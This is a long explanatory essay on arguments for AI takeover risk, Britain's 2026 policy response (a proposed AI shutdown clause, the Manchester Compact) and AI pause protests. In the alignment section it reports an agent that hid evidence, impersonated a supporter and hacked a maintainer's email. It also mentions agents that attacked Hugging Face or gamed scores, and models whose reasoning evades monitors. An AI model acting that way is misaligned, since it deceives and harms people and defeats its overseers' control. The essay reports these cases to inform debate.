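Progress could become much faster if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

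Whether faster research leads to runaway improvement depends on how the time needed to double AI's capability changes. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the next doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling after that takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 40 months (12 / (1 − 0.7)). Physical limits would eventually stop this, but AI might be far beyond human ability by then. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, progress slows, even with AI doing all the research.

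*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divided this feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought. They changed his view of a runaway loop less, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a chip shortage could still hold them back later. He considered such a loop "far from inevitable".

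### Whether developers can align such systems

Paul Christiano, who had helped invent one of the main methods for aligning AI, gave the most prominent warning that November. He opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He runs the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was giving his own opinion.

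In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method he helped to invent, people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. This makes models far more useful, but it rewards them for pleasing the rater. Although pleasing answers are usually helpful too, a sufficiently capable system may find ways to get a high rating without helping, and the rater may not be able to tell.

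Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounted Christiano's example from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had published malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second account posing as a user who supported the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Training had made the agent extremely persistent in completing its task, as it had with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it did not need to hate people to treat the maintainer this way.

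Incidents like this support the claim that current alignment methods fail, but people did catch these failures. The argument depends on whether they would still catch them in a much more capable system. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

One possible answer is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Developers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully explain how models work and towards research that could help safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

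Lindsey also gave a reason for urgency. Developers now catch many problems by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this trend continues, developers will lose their easiest way to notice bad intentions just as models become more dangerous.

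The team gave up on complete understanding partly because partial understanding had become useful, so the announcement was not an admission that interpretability had failed. Lindsey reported progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

Some researchers think alignment is a difficult but manageable engineering problem. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers have advantages over an AI that no parent or employer has over a person. They can examine its internal state, test it in thousands of invented situations, and directly change whatever produced bad behaviour. These advantages help to explain why today's models usually do what people ask. But seeing a model's internal state is much less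 useful if developers cannot interpret it, and tests are less useful if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Mowshowitz described the same disagreement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's approach looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and grim to someone who thinks they are much harder than that. Christiano's view falls somewhere in between. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that fixing the flaws in how developers grade models would help for the next few generations, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

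Several approaches together might have a better chance. If three independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 per cent. But they might all fail for the same reason, for instance if the system had learned to deceive its testers. Christiano's remaining hope was that AI systems would find a solution themselves during a period of very fast progress, but this requires people to trust those systems' alignment research before they know how to align them.

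### From a wrong goal to human extinction

A system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no one able to switch the system off. Bostrom's paperclip machine is an extreme example, and the message board that OpenAI's agents set up to improve their scores is a mild one.

Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable for them. This is a weaker claim than human extinction, because some people could survive a takeover. If the takeover were permanent, it would still be an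 existential catastrophe.

Critics of this premise argue that intelligence alone does not make an AI system powerful, because even a very intelligent system cannot launch a missile or run a factory without some means of controlling it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people can limit what AI systems have access to, much as they limit what individual employees or machines can do, and that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. On this view, governments should concentrate on making banks, power stations and laboratories harder to attack.

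The reply is that people are already giving AI systems access. Companies want agents that can send email, spend money and write code without asking permission, because having to ask makes them less useful. A superhuman system could also persuade, bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could acquire abilities that people would have very little chance against. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest if progress is gradual, because people would then have time to notice failures and tighten controls. It is much weaker if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year.

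### Why companies do not wait

The first three premises would be much less alarming if one careful company could wait. In a post that Irreplaceable quotes, Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Each company can answer that stopping alone would only put a rival ahead.

Christiano told Patel that stopping is also hard because the companies' security was too weak to protect their most valuable research. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company built a dangerous system and then paused to make it safe, thieves could give the same methods to someone who would not pause. He therefore wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security was good enough,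 which he expected to take months, possibly a year. He acknowledged that few people shared this view.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down that autumn, which is evidence against the premise that competition makes restraint impossible. Their short, self-imposed delays better fit a weaker premise, that long delays are unlikely unless rivals agree to them, because a company that delays alone loses ground to its competitors.

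### What a figure such as 10 per cent means

Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a personal judgement of how likely human extinction is, which he reached by weighing arguments, not by experiment. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10 per cent chances of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. People can still make such estimates carefully or carelessly, and an estimate can be inconsistent with the same person's other beliefs.

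Estimates of the risk differ partly because small differences over each premise multiply. Someone might give an 80 per cent chance that superhuman AI arrives within a given period, then a 50 per cent chance that companies build it without solving alignment, 50 per cent that it would then seek power and succeed, and 50 per cent that everyone would die as a result. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. With 90 per cent for the first step and 70 for each of the others, it is 31 per cent. With 60 and 30, it is less than 2 per cent.

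Estimates also differ because people are estimating different things. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them much. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported a much higher number, but over three years and assuming companies took no proactive steps.

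Larger groups of experts have given lower estimates. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which participants argued with one another for months. The participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

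| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | about 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | three years | near 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 100 years | median 5% |
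| AI researchers, 2023 | the same outcome, because people cannot control AI | no limit | median 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | median 0.38% |

The AI researchers' answers depended a good deal on how the question was worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions. Those asked for the chance that AI would ever cause such an outcome gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Those asked for the chance that it would do so through people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

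The same survey found an even bigger discrepancy about timing. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two milestones are similar, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and people who think about AI all day may overrate its importance. Superforecasters have the opposite bias, because they are good at questions where the past is a guide and so are cautious about unprecedented events. In the tournament, they gave an average chance of 2.3 per cent that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent.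 AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This does not prove that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction, but forecasters who expect slow progress in AI will also tend to expect less danger from it.

All these group estimates are from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do a day's work, and respondents might answer differently now. The estimates show at most that many informed people, though not all, consider the risk far too high to ignore. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about one chance in 260 that everyone dies by 2100. Someone can think Hubinger's number is far too high and still want governments to act, though a one in 260 risk may not justify a long pause.

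### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the argument's influence more than to its logic. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the open letter of March 2023 for concentrating on hypothetical dangers and ignoring the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulation to hold the companies responsible, and thought talk of powerful machines obscured the decisions of the people who build them. Many of the marchers who came to King's Cross with Pull the Plug would agree.

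The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in 2025, in survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

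This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide ministers' time, civil servants and money between issues. A department that spends a year negotiating a treaty on superhuman AI may well have fewer people to work on automated benefit decisions. Some policies would help with both, such as making developers liable for harm.

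## How the British government and Parliament responded

Britain had no law specifically about frontier AI in November 2026, so ministers could not simply have ordered a pause. Andy Burnham had been prime minister for about four months. His government had already rejected one proposal for emergency powers over AI and put forward different powers. Nine days after the march, he called for a global agreement on AI safety, but not for a pause.

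### The law as it stood

*Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a written answer for the government in the House of Lords, listed the general laws on data protection, competition, equality and online safety as applying to AI. Separate regulators enforce these laws, including the Information Commission for data protection and Ofcom for online safety. Each can act when an AI product breaks the law it enforces. The Information Commission could, for example, order a company to stop using people's personal data unlawfully in training. But no regulator could stop a company from training a model on the grounds that it might become too capable.

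The AI Security Institute understands frontier models better than any of these regulators, but it has no legal powers over the companies, so it cannot demand a model for testing, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. Testing is voluntary, so Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without giving the institute access first.

The arrangement was still fragile in autumn 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan reported that this work had succeeded, and the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The government had to negotiate because the institute had no legal right to see the models.

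Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later there was still no AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers wanted an international agreement before introducing a bill.

Pause AI UK also thinks no country will pause AI development for long on its own, so it can hardly object to putting international agreement first. But enforcing a treaty in Britain would probably require an Act of Parliament, and if ministers start drafting it only after other countries agree, it could become law a year or more after the treaty. Parliament could instead pass an Act now, and ministers could bring it into force once enough other countries had signed.

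### Adding AI to a cyber security bill

There was no AI bill to amend, so MPs and peers who wanted AI legislation proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. The bill updates the cybersecurity rules for operators of essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends those rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' IT, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and increases the fines. AI systems run in data centres, so members could propose AI amendments within the bill's scope.

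The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled Pause AI UK's own amendment, but it is unclear which of the many proposed changes it was, or whether MPs ever debated it. Mohamed also supported a much better-known amendment on shutting down AI systems, led by another MP, Alex Sobel.

Members of the House of Lords proposed changes that would have brought AI companies or the AI Security Institute into the bill more directly. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes one from Baroness Kidron, who had signed Pause AI UK's letter to Demis Hassabis, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. Their amendment would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. It was a probing amendment, meant to make a minister explain whether the bill already covered language models and AI agents.

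Kidron also proposed letting the institute or the Information Commission bring a small digital company under the rules if its service posed an unusually large risk. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital service providers that rely on AI to follow the institute's guidance. Either change would have given the institute its first formal role in law, though a modest one without the power to refuse permission to train a model.

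### The shutdown clause

Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed giving the government an emergency power to turn off AI systems. By 3 June, his *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) had 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed. Lake and Mohamed had both used Pause AI UK's notes in the December 2025 debate. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* gave the proposal its popular name, the “kill switch”.

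MPs considered the bill on 16 June, and Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes the clause in full. It would have allowed regulations giving a secretary of state the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there was a security or operational failure in important computer networks;
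- an AI system running in a data centre had caused the failure or contributed to it;
- the failure was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Much of the clause dealt with making such an order work. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

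The clause would also have required ministers to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Ministers would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including systems that could "escape human oversight".

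Unlike a pause, the power Sobel proposed would have applied only once a system was causing serious trouble. The clause also covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It might not have covered agents that a company was still testing internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

The clause's duty to install shutdown equipment could still have helped to enforce a pause, because it applied to data centres used for training as well as those that run finished models. If a government had later agreed to a pause, British data centres would already have had a tested way to receive and carry out an order to stop.

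### Why the government refused

Peers were asking for a similar power by September, so the bill had evidently left the Commons without the clause. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported on their call and on the criticism that British firms would still depend too much on foreign technology. Clement-Jones argued in the Lords that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system.

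The fullest available account of the government's answer is second-hand. According to hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026) ("London against an emergency switch for AI"), a Cabinet Office representative rejected the power because the country could not simply switch the technology off, and because blocking models in Britain would not stop companies from developing them abroad. The government held that developers were responsible for investing in safety and keeping reliable control of their products.

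The point about foreign development is sound, but it is a stronger objection to a British ban than to Sobel's clause, which was meant to end an emergency in Britain. If an AI system in a British data centre were disrupting hospitals, turning it off would help the hospitals regardless of what companies were building in California. The government's reasons are stronger if the system is also running in California, because an order to a British data centre would not shut it down there.

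hronika.info also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI catastrophe, as agreeing that measures by one country were pointless without a global agreement. A local ban, he said, would not protect a country from a superintelligence built elsewhere. This supports the government's refusal, but it is also Pause AI's argument for a treaty.

Relying on developers is harder to defend after OpenAI failed to notice its agents attacking Hugging Face that summer. Ministers could reasonably reply that they would have been no quicker, because a government that hears about an emergency from the company always learns of it after the company does.

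### The government's own powers

Ministers sounded more worried as September went on. On the 15th, the day of Pause AI UK's protest at Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state and Burnham's deputy in government, spoke at the Trades Union Congress in Brighton. Foot reported that Haigh said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI, by which she meant industry insiders rather than the protesters. She also said there were huge risks to national security and society without the right "guard-rails". She promised to work with other countries but did not propose a law.

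About a week later, Burnham took the same message to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Burnham's plan to use Britain's year in charge of the G20 to negotiate an agreement. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

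Narayan's statement of 12 October showed that the government was preparing for AI systems to act beyond their instructions. Officials were planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. Ministers were also considering how the cyber bill could deal with "loss of control risks", for instance by requiring organisations to report near misses. Most of the money and effort described in the statement went to cyber defence. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan was extending the work.

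He also announced that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders to verify what AI companies say about their systems. The commitment was small, but it is close to what a pause would need. The draft treaty by researchers at MIRI relies on tamper-resistant chip devices that nobody has yet perfected. If Britain helped to invent them, it could contribute technology to negotiations as well as host them.

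A week later the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would add the details later, after consulting industry, through secondary legislation (rules made under an Act), which Parliament can reject but normally cannot amend.

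Smith (2026) criticised the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for the website UnHerd, arguing that it went much further. He argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refused. The powers would reach developers indirectly, because a developer could count as one of the "critical suppliers" the bill regulates if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

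The two accounts are compatible, because a broad power can have a narrow stated purpose. How much ministers could demand would depend on rules they had not yet written. If Smith read the clause correctly, the clause would let Britain require safety tests that frontier developers had until then agreed to voluntarily. That would be a gain for people who had complained about Google's missing safety report, though ministers still could not stop a company from training its next model.

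Smith objected that Parliament had only one real chance to examine the clause, and that regulation could deprive Britain of access to models it depends on. The article cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the European Union, which has an AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. Britain had no such law, so its delays must have had other causes. If the European law explains the whole difference, it affected about four releases in every hundred, which seems acceptable if the rules prevent serious accidents.

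The bill had not yet passed when the march took place. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill and planned another amendment, which would commit the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Its summary of the bill that day mentioned data centres, faster reporting and tougher fines, but not an emergency power to shut down AI.

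### Parliamentary committees and the march

By the time of the march, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI law and an independent regulator, a call Anadolu Ajansı mentioned in its report on the day. An independent regulator would fill a gap that the AI Security Institute cannot, because the institute is part of a government that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A regulator with its own legal duties could act against a company that ministers were trying to attract.

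A second parliamentary report appeared about five days before the march. The Labour MP Liam Byrne later discussed it with Burnham and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne said the report to the Commons had set out many of the principles the prime minister was now adopting. Committees cannot make the government act, but ministers are expected to respond to their reports, which they are not expected to do for a march.

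No minister is known to have replied directly to the march, which is unsurprising because governments seldom respond to a protest of this size by name. Any effect would have to show in what ministers did next, but they had several more pressing reasons to act than the march.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On Monday 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees and question the prime minister a few times a year. He told them he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". He read aloud parts of a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before.

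The institute's scientists told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities might grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The marchers who spoke to reporters nine days earlier had a similar fear, although the scientists did not mention extinction in the passages Burnham read.

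In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

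The institute was to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami, where the United States would hand over the presidency. Burnham hoped that the G20 would agree on these standards as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain later hosted the summit. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The latest Budget had set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give a separate figure for testing.

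### What prompted the announcement

Burnham told the committee that the intervention came from the AI Security Institute and from conversations with the companies and other leaders. He did not give the march as a reason. People in the AI companies had told the government that "intervention is needed". Two days before the hearing, he had asked Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei how worried they were about the pace of progress.

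A recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, made the subject more urgent. Burnham said the investigation was continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Narayan later advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

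The timing also suggests that the march deserves little credit for the announcement. Burnham had committed to a global agreement in September, two months before the march, and the committee report that Byrne described also came out before it. Burnham did mention "lots of comment from various quarters", which could include campaigners. His silence about the march does not prove that it had no effect, since politicians have little reason to admit that a protest influenced them, but the known facts are enough to explain the announcement without it.

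### How the plan compares with the marchers' demands

Burnham and the marchers both feared losing control of AI and wanted an international solution. They differed most on what companies should do in the meantime.

| What Pause AI UK or its marchers wanted | What the government offered by early December |
|---|---|
| An immediate stop to training more powerful systems | No stop; a principle that humans must always keep control |
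| A treaty signed by every country | A compact among G20 members, with no stated legal force |
| An international agency that must approve training and deployment | Independent experts who can check how developers manage risks |
| A veto for groups of countries over superhuman AI | Nothing comparable |
| A British law to force companies to comply | An AI law only after international agreement; limited new powers in the cyber bill |
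| Stricter rules for AI in general | Wider cyber security rules and proposed international standards |
| Openness about safety tests | Developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly |

Burnham's position is closest to Pause AI UK's on openness, which the group had pressed for in its letter to Hassabis. The two partly match on independent checking. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, where they could learn much more than in a few weeks with a finished model. But he did not say that they could stop a company from continuing if they disliked what they found. Without that power, they could still warn the public, but the warning would be useful only if someone else could act on it.

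Burnham did not say whether his first guardrail would require developers to show that they could control a system before training it, or only to promise to watch for problems and step in. The stricter requirement would work as a pause, because nobody can yet show this for superhuman AI. Negotiators will probably find the weaker one easier to agree on, but every frontier company could say it already complied.

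A compact would also be easier to sign than a treaty. The G20 normally works by consensus and issues political declarations that no court can enforce. That may be the only kind of agreement the United States would accept after Trump's speech in September. Burnham seemed to have this in mind when he spoke to MPs of guardrails and said he was using "President Trump's phrase". But a declaration mild enough for Trump to sign might include only what American companies were already doing.

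The other large difference is the timetable. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027, and Barker warned that Burnham's first four months in office gave little reason to expect his timeline to hold. Chris, a marcher who spoke to Anadolu, feared that AI might far exceed human ability within a year or two. If METR's trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by the time the leaders meet. Under Burnham's plan, companies could keep training more powerful models in the meantime.

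## Other AI protests of 2026 and whether marches change policy

The November march probably had little influence on Burnham's announcement, but one march is weak evidence of whether protests can change policy. Campaigners in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden also called AI protests in the second half of 2026. Social scientists have measured the effects of larger protests about other issues on votes, public opinion and politicians.

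### From San Francisco to Stockholm

*Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on Saturday 11 July and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American group Stop the AI Race wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. Pause AI had made almost the same demand at King's Cross in February.

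The novelist Robin Sloan joined the march and put the crowd in the "low hundreds". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that a protest against AI in general would not have been worth joining, but this one had a clear objective that the companies could meet. Sloan also quoted a post in which the Anthropic Institute said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That is close to the promise the marchers wanted, but it depends on verification methods that nobody has built yet.

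Protests were small in the weeks after September's warnings from inside the companies. On Thursday 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Pause AI's German branch demonstrated in Berlin that week, in one of the first rallies of its kind in the country. The branch demonstrated there again on 1 November, asking the German government to start negotiations on an international AI agreement. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

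Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions founded the American group Irreplaceable in August. It called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October with 18 partner organisations, including Women's March and National Nurses United. They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people at the one in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200, but nobody seems to have published a count.

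The protests of Saturday 14 November were aimed at a summit in China, where President Trump was soon to meet President Xi. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, to ask the two presidents for a deal to end the AI race. Stop the AI Race and Pause IA, the French branch of Pause AI, helped to organise it. The notice also listed marches that day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) ("Protesters outside OpenAI call for a 'brake' on the AI race") presumably describes the one in San Francisco. No turnout figure has emerged for any of the four marches.

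On Saturday 5 December, several hundred people protested in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports. Pause AI's Swedish branch organised the protest and wanted a pause on the most advanced systems until developers could make them safe. Stockholm has about a ninth of London's population, so its turnout was probably larger than London's in November as a share of population.

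| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | hundreds | a promise from each company head to pause if all the others do |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | about two dozen in San Francisco; no national total | a freeze while the public and Congress set rules |
| 1 November | Berlin | Pause AI's German branch | about 90 | an international AI agreement |
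| 14 November | Paris and three US cities | Stop the AI Race, Pause IA and others | unknown | an American–Chinese deal to end the AI race |
| 21 November | London | Pause AI UK | hundreds, or about 1,000 | a halt to training more powerful systems |
| 5 December | Stockholm | Pause AI's Swedish branch | several hundred | a pause until advanced AI is safe |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | hundreds | democratic control of AI and action on data centres and present harms |

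Turnout seems to have depended a good deal on the day of the week. In San Francisco, the weekday protests each drew about two dozen people, while the Saturday march drew hundreds.

### The same route two weeks later

The March Against the Machines in London on 5 December also went from the BBC to Downing Street, but Pull the Plug's supporters marched for different reasons. Murden (2026) covered it in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* for Socialist Worker, a newspaper that openly sided with the marchers. The marchers carried giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A speaker from the group Nijjor Manush attacked plans for a data centre on the site of an old brewery in Brick Lane, east London, where she said people needed housing. A student talked about graduating into a stagnant economy.

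A group of 35 had come by coach from north Devon, where XLinks wants to build a data centre near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about how much water the data centre would use after a very dry year. XLinks says its cooling system would not drain local supplies.

The two districts around the site together have about 170,000 people. If the whole country had sent marchers at the same rate, about 14,000 would have come. People seem much more likely to march over a planned building nearby than over a warning about future systems, although Pull the Plug also helped turnout by letting groups book buses and pay what they could.

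Pull the Plug's demands are easier for a British government to meet alone, because ministers and councils decide where data centres go and Parliament can regulate the use of AI in public services. Pause AI UK's main demand needs the agreement of other governments, so a march can achieve it only indirectly. Pull the Plug had also invited marchers to an assembly that afternoon to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

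### Two paths to a pause

Joseph Miller has outlined two ways Pause AI UK's work could lead to a pause. He is working towards both and does not claim to know which is more likely.

In one scenario, the group becomes a lobby with 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers. Each MP would have 20 of them in the constituency, who would write regularly and come to meetings together. The group would send a briefing whenever a politician dealt with AI. After a serious AI accident, volunteers would urge every large newspaper to mention a global pause and protest outside Downing Street daily until the prime minister opened negotiations.

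Miller uses the American sugar lobby as a model. Sugar growers are few, but each gains a lot from the import limits that keep prices high, while each shopper loses only a little and hardly notices. Politicians therefore hear far more from the growers. A pause would spread its benefits over everyone and concentrate its costs on a few very rich companies, so the AI companies are in the growers' position. Pause AI UK would have to make up for that disadvantage with conviction.

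Ten thousand volunteers would also be slightly too few, because putting 20 in each of the 650 constituencies would take 13,000 people, and more if they clustered in London and university towns. Growing from the 20 or so regular volunteers of mid-2026 to 10,000 takes nine doublings. If the number doubled every seven months, as in Miller's scenario for protests, the group would reach 10,000 in autumn 2031. Starting from the 100 or so people who reliably turned up at events, it would reach 10,000 in spring 2030.

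Miller thought the group had roughly a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 people before AI transformed society, or about 50 per cent if it could afford ten staff. But for this estimate he counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests.

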